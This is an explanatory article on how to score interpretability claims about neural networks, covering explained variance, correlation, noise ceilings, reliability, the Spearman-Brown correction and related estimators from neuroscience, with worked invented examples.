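# Noise ceilings and reference targets for evaluating interpretability claims about neural networks

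## What it means to score an explanation of a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Developers don't write the weights by hand, but choose a training procedure that adjusts them until the program does well on examples. The network takes an input, such as a sentence, and computes an output, such as a probability for each possible next word, through a series of layers. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Inspecting the weights does not reveal why a given input leads to a given output, and interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts interpretability with only observing a model's outputs, and describes its aim as finding out what the model has learned in training and what makes it behave in a certain way.

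An explanation of a neural network is a claim that may be wrong. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. In their account, a person understands a network's decisions if knowing its mechanisms lets that person predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal with it. Much of the testing follows this idea. A researcher uses the explanation to predict some quantity, then computes how well the predictions agree with a measured quantity or accepted answer, called the *reference target*. The resulting score means little without knowing the highest score possible and the score an uninformative explanation would get.

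### Claims and their reference targets

Many claims take the form "this property is encoded here". To test one, researchers use a *probe*, a simple model that learns to predict a property from a network's internal activations. According to Barez and colleagues, the probe is often a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. Typical properties include a word's part of speech, the syntactic structure of a sentence, and the location of a place. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that Llama-2, a language model from Meta, represents the coordinates of named places. Garg (2026) later re-examined this claim in *How High Is 0.6?*. To test it, researchers pass place names through the network, record the activations, fit the probe on some of the places, and use it to predict the latitude and longitude of the rest. The true coordinates are the reference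 target. Accurate predictions show that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

The claim "this part of the input mattered" is an *attribution*, a score for how much an input part, an internal component or a training example contributed to an output. The most direct way to get one is *ablation*, which means removing or replacing part of the input or network and recording how the output changes. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) did this with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, each paired with a short passage. They deleted one sentence at a time, making 27,516 deletions across 3,270 prompts, and measured how far each deletion shifted the model's preference between "true" and "false". Other attribution methods delete nothing. Saliency maps, for example, use the network's gradients (the rates at which the output responds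 to tiny changes in the input) to estimate how sensitive the output is to each pixel or word. Barez and colleagues warn that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, so these estimates need a reference target to be checked against. The measured effect of an ablation can serve as that target.

Researchers also claim to know what a part of the network responds to, as in "this feature fires on X". The simplest such part is a single neuron, which is one number among the activations. If it is large whenever the text contains the word "blue" and near zero otherwise, and if changing it pushes the output towards or away from blue things, then "blue" is a fair description. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum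 of a few features from a large learned dictionary. These features are often easier to describe than neurons, but the autoencoder does not provide the descriptions.

Language models now write much of that description. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) established this approach, and OpenAI released GPT-4's explanations of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. In simulation scoring, a second language model receives only the written explanation and predicts how strongly the neuron or feature will respond to each word of some text. The explanation's score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual activations, which are the reference target.

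### Explained variance and correlation

Suppose a neuron's explanation is "things that are blue", and a language model uses it to predict the neuron's response to five words. The numbers below are invented.

| Word | Actual activation | Predicted activation | Squared error | Squared distance of actual value from the mean (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slate | 0 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| jazz | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
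| lagoon | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| denim | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| blue | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| Total | | | 16 | 40 |

The right-hand total, 40, is the squared error from guessing the neuron's average, 4, every time. This is the variation to be explained. The explanation leaves a squared error of 16. *Explained variance*, written R², is the share of the original error that the explanation removes, 1 − 16/40 = 0.6. A perfect prediction scores 1 and a constant guess at the mean scores 0. The score has no lower limit because predictions can be arbitrarily worse than guessing the mean, as stated in the documentation for scikit-learn's *r2_score*, a standard software function for calculating R².

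The correlation between the two columns of activations is 0.8. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other, whatever the line's height or steepness. Adding 10 to every prediction in the table would leave the correlation at 0.8 but lower R² to −11.9. Squaring the correlation gives 0.64, the explained variance these predictions would reach after the best possible shifting and scaling, which is slightly more than their current 0.6.

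The difference matters when comparing reports, since some fields publish correlations and others publish R². A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an explained variance of at most 0.36. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports mean simulation scores between 0.567 and 0.705 for written explanations of sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia-160M, a small language model, depending on the collection of text used. Those scores are correlations, and squaring them gives a range of roughly 0.32 to 0.50.

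### Why a score of 0.6 is ambiguous

An explanation with an R² of 0.6 might be perfect or have no explanatory value, even though the score seems to mean that it is a little over half right.

An explanation that scores 0.6 might still be perfect if its target is noisy. Neuroscientists have this problem when they test models of the brain against recordings. When a person sees the same picture twice, the two recordings differ, and no model that predicts the response from the picture can predict the difference. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* that raw scores therefore confound the quality of the model with the reliability of the data. The remedy is to estimate the *noise ceiling*, the highest score an explanation could be expected to reach given the noise in the target, and then measure how much of the explainable variance the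 model explains. If the noise ceiling is 0.62, an explanation that scores 0.6 has little room to improve.

This kind of noise affects scores for neural network explanations as well as measurements of brains. When van der Ben and colleagues redrew the sample of example texts from the same collection, the ten features with the best simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance. The average scores stayed fairly steady, but the scores of individual features did not, and researchers rely on those individual scores when they pick a feature for closer study.

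Even a perfectly measured target can also be impossible to predict if the input does not contain enough information. A network that receives only the name "Springfield" cannot determine which of the many towns with that name the writer meant, so a probe's failure to recover the right coordinates is not evidence that the network represents geography poorly. An *information ceiling* is the highest score that any predictor could reach from a stated set of information, such as the network's full input. This ceiling can change while the network stays the same. In a controlled experiment, Garg fed the same trained network a different mix of data, and a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The best score attainable from the input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe still recovered about as large a share of what was available. The drop in the probe's score therefore did not show that the representation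 had broken down.

The opposite danger is that something trivial already predicts the target. Garg revisited the geography result and predicted the coordinates of places around the world from counts of short runs of letters in their names, without a language model, reaching an R² of 0.61. Spelling helps predict location because place names follow local languages. The published probes scored higher, so the claim about Llama-2 survives, but a probe that scored 0.6 on the same task would not have supported it. EleutherAI, a research group that works on automated explanations, describes a similar weakness in simulation scoring. If an explanation is too broad, the simulating model can mark the word "stop" in every context and still achieve a high correlation, even though the explanation misses what distinguishes the contexts in which the feature is active.

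The *floor* is the score that simple information or chance structure can already reach without the thing the claim is about. The *headroom* is the range between the floor and the ceiling, and a score can support the claim only within that range. A score of 0.6 is close to the best possible if the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.65, but it barely supports the claim if the floor is 0.58 and the ceiling is 0.95. Somebody has to set both boundaries by deciding what counts as simple information and what counts as noise, and two careful people may decide differently.

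### Noise ceilings and ceiling effects

Psychologists and educational testers use a similar phrase, *ceiling effect*, for a different problem, in which a measure's scale does not extend high enough to distinguish among the best performers. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) illustrates this with simulated examinees. As their average ability rose on a fixed test, the share with perfect papers went from 0.2% to about 25%, and the number of distinct ability estimates among the top fifth fell from 369 to about 43. No statistical model could separate the examinees with perfect papers, because their answers were identical.

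A noise ceiling can be well below the top of the scale, at 0.4 for example, and scores below it can still separate better explanations from worse ones. A low noise ceiling calls for a more reliable measurement of the target, often an average over many recordings, whereas an examination with a ceiling effect needs harder questions.

The noise ceiling is sometimes confused with the highest score achieved so far. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 tests of language models and found that 29 showed saturation, which it defines as the leading models scoring near the top of what anyone has achieved and too close together to tell apart reliably. It used the highest score that any model had reached as a stand-in for the noise ceiling. This works for the paper's purpose, but the highest score rises whenever a better model arrives, whereas a noise ceiling depends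 on the target and changes only when someone measures the target differently.

Interpretability has its own ceiling effects. Researchers commonly grade a sparse autoencoder by how much of the variance in the original activations its reconstruction explains. In some networks, a single direction along which a few activations are enormous accounts for up to 99.9% of that variance. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that an autoencoder can then explain 99.96% of the total variance while missing 33% of the variance outside that direction, because a third of the remaining 0.1% is only about 0.03 percentage points. The scores of good and mediocre autoencoders therefore differ only in the last decimal places. Repeating the measurement would not help, because noise does not cause this effect.

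### Where noise could enter a deterministic system

Brain recordings are noisy because neurons vary from one trial to the next, instruments are imperfect, and recording time is limited. A trained network, by contrast, has fixed weights, and the same input ordinarily produces the same activations every time. Chlenski and colleagues reran their sentence deletions five times. The correlation between runs was 1.000 for the five open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, and about 0.95 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI runs on its own servers. On a simple reading, an open model has a noise ceiling of exactly 1, and any shortfall in the score is due to the explanation.

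Few interpretability claims are about one number from one run. The claim that a feature responds to blue things covers text in general, but the test uses only a sample, and the language model that turns the description into predictions might have made different predictions. Other claims extend beyond the particular network. The *training seed* is the random number that sets a network's initial weights and the order in which it sees its data, so training with the same recipe but a different seed gives a different network. Sparse autoencoders are also networks with training seeds. In the affected networks, Delisle and Tan compared autoencoders from separate training runs and found that, on average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one had no match in the other, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

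Some of that disagreement came from the method. More than one small set of features can add up to the dominant direction, so each run rebuilt it from a different set. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top-50 features common to both runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, depending on the network. Whether the remaining variation is noise depends on the claim. Researchers can ignore it if they are describing the features of one particular autoencoder, but not if they claim to have found the features of the underlying network, because a second run with another seed may give a different list.

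## How unreliable measurement limits the attainable score

Once a researcher has decided which variation counts as noise, the amount of that noise sets the noise ceiling. Psychologists worked out the argument for this in the early twentieth century to judge how far to trust mental test results. It uses two ideas from statistics, variance and covariance. The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared difference from their mean. The covariance of two paired sets is the average product of their differences from their respective means, so it is large when the two rise and fall together and zero when they are unrelated.

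### Signal, noise and reliability

Suppose a researcher uses a language model on a company's servers to measure the effects of deleting eight sentences, then runs the whole measurement again and gets slightly different numbers. The second run is a *repeat*, a new measurement of the same target in which only the sources of variation regarded as noise may change. The numbers below are invented.

| Deleted sentence | Signal | First run | Second run |
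|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The researcher sees only the two right-hand columns. The signal is the value that the average would settle on if the runs continued forever. Each measurement Y is the sum of this signal S and some noise E:

Y = S + E

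Psychologists call S the "true score". The textbook chapter *Reliability* calls the term something of a misnomer, because the true score includes any error that the instrument repeats every time. Averaging cancels random errors but not a consistent bias. For example, if deleting a sentence always disrupts the model by breaking up the passage, that disruption is part of the true score, even if it has little to do with the sentence's importance.

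The model assumes that the noise averages zero, has no relation to the signal, and is independent from one run to the next. The variances then add up, so Var(Y) = Var(S) + Var(E), which in the table is 4 = 3 + 1. *Reliability*, written ρ, is the share of the measurement's variance that is reproducible:

ρ = Var(S) / Var(Y) = 3/4 = 0.75

Computing ρ directly requires knowing the signal, but the correlation between two repeated runs equals ρ. The covariance of the runs, Cov(S + E₁, S + E₂), expands into four terms. The three that involve noise are zero, which leaves Var(S). A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances). Both runs have the same variance, so that product is Var(Y), and the correlation is Var(S)/Var(Y), or ρ. The two runs in the table do correlate at exactly 0.75.

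### The best possible prediction

A perfect explanation would predict the signal for every sentence. It could not predict the noise, which is unrelated to anything about the sentence, so its errors would be exactly E. Its explained variance is therefore

R² = 1 − Var(E)/Var(Y) = ρ

In the table, the signal differs from each result of the first run by 1. The squared errors add up to 8, compared with 32 for guessing the mean every time, so R² is 1 − 8/32 = 0.75.

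The highest correlation is √ρ, or about 0.87, because the covariance between S and Y is Var(S), and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives √(Var(S)/Var(Y)). The statistics text *Classical Measurement Errors* gives the equivalent result that the correlation between two parallel measurements equals the squared correlation between a measurement and the true score.

A perfect explanation correlates with the first run at 0.87, while a second run of the same measurement correlates with the first at only 0.75, because the second run has noise of its own and the perfect explanation has none.

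Could a cleverer predictor beat the signal? Let X be the input and f(X) any prediction made from it. The average measurement for a given input is E[Y|X], the expected value of Y once X is known. The mean squared error of f then splits into two parts, the noise around E[Y|X] and the squared distance between f(X) and E[Y|X]. The choice of f affects only the second part, which is smallest, at zero, when f(X) equals E[Y|X]. So the highest possible R² is

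Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

and the highest possible correlation is its square root. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* proves the result for correlation. Because f(X) contains no noise, its covariance with Y equals its covariance with E[Y|X], and a covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The prediction reaches that limit when it is E[Y|X] itself or any upward-sloping straight-line function of it.

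This general form allows the size of the noise to vary between inputs. It also relates the noise ceiling to the information ceiling. If X only partly determines the signal, E[Y|X] varies less and the maximum falls, even without measurement noise.

In the sentence-deletion experiments of Chlenski and colleagues, reruns of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 correlated at about 0.95. The formula therefore gives a ceiling of 0.95 for R² and 0.97 for correlation, so rerun noise lowers the maximum score an explanation can reach only slightly.

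Reliability also depends on which inputs the researcher chooses. Luck Lab's *Why experimentalists should ignore reliability and focus on precision* explains that, all else being equal, testing a more varied group of people raises reliability even though the instrument is no more precise. The same holds for sentences. If the researcher tested only sentences of middling importance, and the signal variance fell from 3 to 1 while the noise variance stayed at 1, reliability would drop from 0.75 to 0.5. A noise ceiling estimated on one collection of text therefore may not apply to another.

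### The missing square root

Suppose an explanation's predictions correlate at 0.60 with the first run, where reliability is 0.75. Squaring the correlation gives an explained variance of 0.36. A perfect explanation would reach 0.75. The share of explainable variance that this explanation accounts for is

0.36 / 0.75 = 0.48

The calculation can also stay in correlations. A perfect explanation would correlate at √0.75 = 0.87, so the normalised correlation is

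0.60 / 0.87 = 0.69

This is an estimate of how well the predictions would correlate with the signal itself. The two answers agree, because 0.69 squared is 0.48.

The reliability, 0.75, is the ceiling for R². The common mistake is to divide the correlation by it, which gives 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. People make this mistake because the reliability is itself a correlation between two runs, so it looks like the highest correlation any explanation could achieve. Under the mistaken rule, a perfect explanation would score 0.87 / 0.75, or about 1.15, which is above the maximum of 1.

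Van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart (2025), in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, warn that this misreading sets the ceiling too low and so makes models look closer to perfect than they are. Their analysis of the literature suggests that it is the most common interpretation of ceilings based on split-half reliability, which researchers compute by dividing the repeats into two groups and correlating the group averages. Maier and colleagues also include the omitted square root in a checklist of common pitfalls, and they warn against the opposite error of taking the root when the score is already an R². In the example, that error would turn 0.48 into 0.36/0.87 = 0.42.

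One published case is *Improving Machine Vision Using Human Perceptual Representations*, which tested models of how dissimilar objects look to people. The researchers split their participants into two random groups, correlated the groups' perceptual distances, and adjusted the result to reflect the full number of participants. They treated this figure as the upper limit on a model's correlation. They divided the model's correlation by it, squared the result, and reported that as the percentage of variance explained. With the numbers above, this gives 0.80² = 0.64, but the correct share is 0.48.

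Dividing by the reliability ρ instead of its square root multiplies the normalised correlation by 1/√ρ, so the error grows as reliability falls. The factor is 1.15 at a reliability of 0.75 and 1.83 at 0.3. Someone comparing explanations across several targets could therefore conclude that the noisiest target is the best understood.

### Averaging repeats

A researcher who wants a higher ceiling can average several repeats and use the average as the reference target. The signal is the same in every repeat and survives the averaging intact. Independent noise partly cancels, and its variance falls to Var(E)/n for n repeats. Substituting this into the definition of reliability gives

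ρₙ = Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(E)/n) = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Charles Spearman and William Brown published versions of this formula in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a mental test would become with more questions. For a target with a reliability of 0.3, the formula gives the following ceilings.

| Repeats averaged | Reliability, and highest R² | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
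| 2 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The first few repeats raise the R² ceiling the most. Going from one repeat to ten adds 0.51, and forty more add only about 0.14.

The same explanation gets a different raw score in each row of the table. The explanation from the previous example, whose correlation with the signal is 0.69, would correlate with this noisier target at 0.38 for a single repeat and at 0.62 for an average of ten. Dividing each score by its matching ceiling, 0.55 or 0.90, gives 0.69 in both cases. The ceiling has to match the target the researcher actually used, because dividing the single-repeat score by the ten-repeat ceiling would make the explanation look much worse than it is. For this reason, *THINGS-data* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) provides separate noise ceilings for its brain scans according to how many trials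 an analysis averages.

### When the prediction is noisy too

Everything so far assumes that the explanation gives the same prediction each time. This is often untrue in interpretability, where another run of a simulating model or another training seed can change the predictions.

Spearman had dealt with noise on both sides in 1904. Let the prediction be A = S_A + E_A and the target B = S_B + E_B, with reliabilities ρ_A and ρ_B. If the two noise terms are unrelated to each other and to both signals, they add nothing to the covariance of A and B, but they do increase the variances by which the correlation divides it. The observed correlation is therefore weaker than the correlation between the signals:

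r_observed = r_true × √(ρ_A × ρ_B)

This is Spearman's attenuation formula. Since r_true cannot exceed 1, the highest expected correlation is √(ρ_A × ρ_B) and the highest squared correlation is ρ_A × ρ_B. The psychology paper *Lexical selection in the semantically blocked cyclic naming task* gives the same limit as a general rule for research on individual differences. The earlier results are special cases of the formula. A prediction with no noise has ρ_A = 1, so its highest expected correlation is √ρ_B. Two repeats of one target have the same signal and reliability, so their expected correlation is √(ρ × ρ) = ρ.

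In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) estimated this ceiling for networks that predict how authentic AI-generated images look to people. The average ratings from 25 participants had a reliability of 0.67, which puts the ceiling for a noiseless prediction at 0.82. They then trained ten copies of each of six network designs from different seeds. Agreement between copies of the same design ranged from 0.81 to 0.91 across designs. Accounting for this imperfect agreement lowered the ceiling for a single trained copy to between 0.74 and 0.78. *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* likewise calculates its ceiling from the reliability of each participant's brain data and that of a single instance of its network.

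A two-sided ceiling also corrects for the model's own inconsistency. In Re Depaolini and Hasson's results, the designs ResNet152 and EfficientNetB3 correlated with the ratings at 0.51 and 0.50. ResNet152's copies agreed more closely with one another, so its ceiling was higher, at 0.78 against 0.75. Dividing by these ceilings gives 0.65 for ResNet152 and 0.67 for EfficientNetB3, which reverses their order. The gap is too small to matter here, but a larger difference in consistency could change a conclusion. The correction suits a claim about what a design tends to learn, but someone who intends to use one particular copy will be affected by all of its errors, whatever their source. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since ResNet152 tied for the most consistent design but had the largest average prediction error.

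A brain study shows how much the ceiling can depend on the model being tested. In *A task-general connectivity model reveals variation in convergence of cortical inputs*, King, Shahshahani and colleagues (2023) asked whether each small part of the cerebellum receives input from one region of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, or from many. They scanned 24 people performing a wide range of tasks and used activity in the neocortex to predict activity at each point in the cerebellum. A winner-take-all model predicted each point's activity from a single cortical region, while a ridge regression model used a weighted sum over all regions.

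Both the target and the predictions came from noisy scans. The target, cerebellar activity, correlated at 0.51 across two sessions with the same tasks. To find the reliability of a model's predictions, King and colleagues applied its weights to the cortical scans from each session and correlated the two sets of predictions. They used each model's estimated weights because the true weights are unknown. The resulting ceiling for each model is the correlation to expect if that model were the true one. A model that uses one small, noisy region makes less reliable predictions than a model that averages over many regions, so its ceiling is lower.

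The models that allowed several inputs had an average raw correlation of 0.257. After normalisation, the ridge model reached 0.67, or about 45% of the systematic variance in cerebellar activity. Correcting only for noise in the cerebellar data would have given roughly 0.257/√0.51 = 0.36, or 13%, so most of the increase comes from correcting for noise in the cortical data used as the model's input. That correction is reasonable for testing whether the pattern of connections is right, but the raw score is the relevant one for predicting cerebellar activity from a real scan.

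Normalisation also divides each model's score by that model's own ceiling. A model with badly estimated weights may make unreliable predictions, which lower its ceiling and inflate its normalised score. The ridge model beat winner-take-all both before and after normalisation, which is more convincing than either result alone.

### Shared noise and changing signals

The derivations rely on noise being independent, and the consequences of breaking that assumption depend on where the noise is shared.

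Noise shared between repeats makes the ceiling look too high. Suppose that half of the noise variance in the sentence-deletion example came from a temporary server setting that affected both runs. The covariance between the runs would be 3.5 instead of 3, and their correlation 3.5/4 = 0.875. A researcher would take 0.875 as the ceiling for R², but a perfect explanation of the signal would reach only 0.75 and would seem to miss a seventh of what it could explain. More repeats under the same setting would not help, because averaging cannot remove an error that every repeat contains. Maier and colleagues show that noise of this kind inflates all the common estimates of the ceiling, because shared noise is included in the estimated signal.

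However, they do not count every unwanted influence as shared noise. If a film scene changes viewers' heart rate each time they see it, and this affects the scans, the effect counts as signal. It is reproducible, and a model that knows the film could in principle predict it.

Noise shared between the prediction and the target inflates the score and can push it past the supposed maximum. If two measurements of the same signal each have a reliability of 0.75, Spearman's formula limits their correlation to 0.75, but they will correlate at 0.875 if they share half their noise variance. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) therefore assumes that the noise terms are unrelated to each other and to the signals before correcting a correlation for noise on both sides. Head movements and bodily rhythms disturb neighbouring parts of the brain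 together, so King and colleagues used cortical activity from one session to predict cerebellar activity in another, which kept the two sides from sharing these disturbances. A similar problem arises when a probe is tested on the same noisy measurements used to fit it, since the probe can learn their noise. Testing on separate measurements avoids this if their noise is independent of the noise in the original measurements.

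The other main assumption is that the signal stays the same across repeats. People may respond differently to a picture once it is familiar, as Maier and colleagues note, and a company may update its language model between two runs. Such changes make repeats disagree, so they look like noise and lower the estimated ceiling. But an explanation that accounted for the familiarity or the update could predict these changes, and might then score above the estimated ceiling.

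## Estimating a noise ceiling from repeated measurements

The noise ceiling depends on the variance of the signal, which researchers can't observe directly and instead estimate from repeated measurements. Most of the methods come from neuroscience, where a repeat is usually called a "trial".

Some researchers score an explanation against the average of n repeats and others against each repeat separately. These targets have different ceilings, so they need different estimators. Extra repeats make the estimate of the single-repeat ceiling more accurate but do not change the ceiling itself.

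The invented sentence-deletion measurements from the previous section provide a check on each method, because their signal variance is 3 and their noise variance is 1 by construction. The true correlation ceilings are therefore √(3/3.5) = 0.93 for the average of the two runs and √(3/4) = 0.87 for a single run.

### Ceilings for averaged repeats

The split-half method starts from the correlation r between the averages of two random halves of the repeats. This is the reliability of an average of only n/2 repeats. Spearman and Brown's formula converts it to the reliability of an average of all n, a step known as the Spearman–Brown correction. For twice as many repeats, the formula is

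corrected reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.60 between halves becomes 1.20/1.60 = 0.75. That is the ceiling for R², and its square root, 0.87, is the ceiling for correlation. In the sentence-deletion example, each half is a single run, so the correlation of 0.75 between the runs becomes 0.86. The square root of 0.86 is 0.93, which is the true value.

Different splits give different estimates, so researchers average over many splits. Twenty repeats can be split in half in 92,378 ways, as Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016) point out in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, and most studies use a random selection. Maier and colleagues advise averaging after the Spearman–Brown correction but before taking the square root, because the other order adds a bias.

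The across-trial variance method needs no splitting. For each input, the researcher calculates the variance of the repeats around their own average, then averages these variances over all inputs to estimate the noise variance, Var(E). The variance of the averaged measurements, Var(Ȳ), contains the signal variance plus Var(E)/n. Subtracting the noise leaves the signal:

ceiling = √( (Var(Ȳ) − Var(E)/n) / Var(Ȳ) )

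In the example, the averages of the two runs have a variance of 3.5 and the estimated noise variance is 1. The ceiling is √((3.5 − 0.5)/3.5) = 0.93, which is again correct.

If one run gives higher numbers throughout, the constant shift will be counted as noise unless the researcher first subtracts each run's mean. The variance across repeats also needs the divisor n − 1, because the repeats lie closer to their own average than to the true signal. Dividing by n in the example would halve the estimated noise and raise the ceiling from 0.93 to 0.96.

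This way of separating signal variance from noise variance goes back to *How Linear Are Auditory Cortical Responses?* (Sahani and Linden, 2002), which measured how well a simple class of models could predict neurons' responses to sound. These models predict a response as a weighted sum over the sound's spectrogram, a chart of its loudness at each pitch and moment. They captured no more than 40% of the response variance related to the sound.

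Hsu, Borst and Theunissen took a different route in 2004 and divided a model's correlation by a maximum estimated from split halves. Schoppe and colleagues later proved that the two approaches correct for the same quantity, and that a direct formula can replace the random splits:

signal variance = (variance of the sum of the repeats − sum of their variances) / (n(n − 1))

The estimated signal variance is the average covariance between pairs of repeats, which is (14 − 8)/2 = 3 in the sentence-deletion example. Dividing the covariance between the prediction and the averaged measurement by √(signal variance × variance of the prediction) gives the normalised correlation in one step. *Temporal recurrence as a general mechanism to explain neural responses* uses the same formulas for recordings from the auditory system. For recordings with only one repeat, the paper sets the normalised correlation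 equal to the raw correlation, which amounts to assuming a ceiling of 1.

*Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) compares the direct formula with a simulation for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The simulation generates noise-free responses, adds noise of the estimated size, and records the typical correlation between the noise-free and noisy responses. Both methods gave the same answers, but the simulation took 0.06 seconds for each point in the brain, while the formula took 0.00007 seconds.

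They also showed that estimating noise only from variation within scanning runs makes the ceiling too high, because responses can also change from one run to the next. Calculating the variance across runs includes these changes.

Sometimes the estimated noise exceeds the total variance, which leaves a negative number under the square root. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues then set the ceiling to zero. Maier and colleagues found that when the signal is weak and the inputs are few, this convention makes the average ceiling across many targets too high, because it raises the estimates that chance pushed below zero without lowering those that chance made too high.

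### Correcting the score directly

A researcher can also remove the noise from the score without calculating a separate ceiling. Pospisil and Bair (2021) do this in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*. Suppose there are m inputs, and the target for each is an average of n repeats. Let T be the total sum of squared distances of the targets from their mean, and let P be the part of T that the predictions account for after the best shifting and scaling. Their estimate of the squared correlation with the signal is

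(P − Var(E)/n) / (T − (m − 1) × Var(E)/n)

Noise adds (m − 1) × Var(E)/n to the total on average, and the denominator subtracts this amount. A small part of the noise correlates by chance with the predictions, so the numerator also needs a correction.

Pospisil and Bair tested the formula on simulated neurons with 362 inputs, four repeats, and a signal variance half as large as the noise variance. Although the predictions were perfect, the uncorrected squared correlation averaged only 0.67. The corrected one averaged 1.00, and 90% of its values lay between 0.93 and 1.07.

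They also compared the new formula with earlier methods. Those of Sahani and Linden, Hsu and colleagues, and Schoppe and colleagues performed about as well, but a method that divided by a corrected split-half reliability did much worse. In a noisier simulation where the true answer was 0.5, its estimates averaged 1.04. The averaged targets had a reliability of 0.5, so the error is roughly what a missing square root would produce.

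Such an estimate can still be very uncertain. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing repeats and recalculates the score each time. With 40 inputs and four repeats, the bootstrap intervals lay almost entirely below the true value, because the resampled data contain additional noise. Pospisil and Bair devised another method whose intervals contained the true value as often as they should. When they applied it to real neurons that respond to moving dots, one neuron had a corrected score of 0.59 but an interval from 0 to 1, so the recording could not show how well the model fit that neuron.

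### Ceilings for single repeats

Averaging across repeats can cancel real signal. If sixteen people watch the same film, each person is one repeat, but a given point in the brain may have a slightly different function in each of them. Researchers often fit a model to each person separately instead, so they need the noise ceiling for a single repeat.

Leave-one-out correlation correlates each repeat with the average of the others, then averages those correlations. Trial-to-mean correlation does the same but includes the repeat itself in the average it is compared with. The table below shows the values to expect in the sentence-deletion example, where the true ceiling is 0.87, if the researcher had made more runs.

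| Runs | Leave-one-out correlation | Trial-to-mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The leave-one-out value underestimates the ceiling because the average of the other runs still contains some noise, while the trial-to-mean value overestimates it because the run's own noise appears on both sides of the correlation. The true ceiling therefore lies between the two values, and the gap narrows with more repeats. This can fail if one repeat is much less noisy than the rest. According to Maier and colleagues, the trial-to-mean value is a safe upper bound only when the repeat's noise variance is at least half the average.

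Leave-one-out prediction replaces the simple average with a fitted model. Schrimpf and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for comparing language models with brain recordings. The researcher holds out one person and fits a linear regression that predicts the activity at one point in that person's brain from all the measured points in a pool of other people. The correlation between prediction and recording, on a part of the data that the regression has not seen, is the estimate. The researcher repeats this with larger and larger pools and fits the curve

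estimate = c × (1 − e^(−n/τ))

where n is the size of the pool and τ determines how fast the curve levels off. The fitted value of c is the estimated ceiling for an unlimited number of people. The attraction of this method is that it treats other brains as researchers treat a neural network's activations, as a set of features from which to predict one person's responses.

This works only if the training and test data are independent. Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring moments resemble each other, and a random division would put near-copies of the test data into the training data. Maier and colleagues recommend testing on continuous blocks of time with unused gaps around them. They also recommend filtering the training and test data separately, because filtering them together can spread information between them.

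### Ceilings for similarity matrices

Representational similarity analysis compares a network with a brain without predicting responses. It tests whether inputs that produce similar activity in one also do so in the other. For each system, the researcher calculates how different the activity patterns are for every pair of inputs and enters the results in a dissimilarity matrix. The score is the correlation between the two matrices.

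In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) estimate an upper and a lower bound on the noise ceiling for this score. For the upper bound, they standardise every participant's matrix, average them, and correlate the average with each individual matrix. No other matrix can have a higher average correlation with this set of participants. This bound overestimates what the true model would achieve, because the average includes some of these participants' noise. For the lower bound, they correlate each participant's matrix with the average of the others.

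These are the same trial-to-mean and leave-one-out calculations. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes the two edges as the scores of an overly flexible model that contains the true one, tested first on the data used to fit it and then on a participant left out of the fitting.

Nili and colleagues recommend looking for a better model if the best one falls short of the ceiling. Reaching the ceiling does not prove a model correct. If the best model reaches a ceiling far below 1, they recommend getting better measurements, because the present data cannot reveal any remaining faults.

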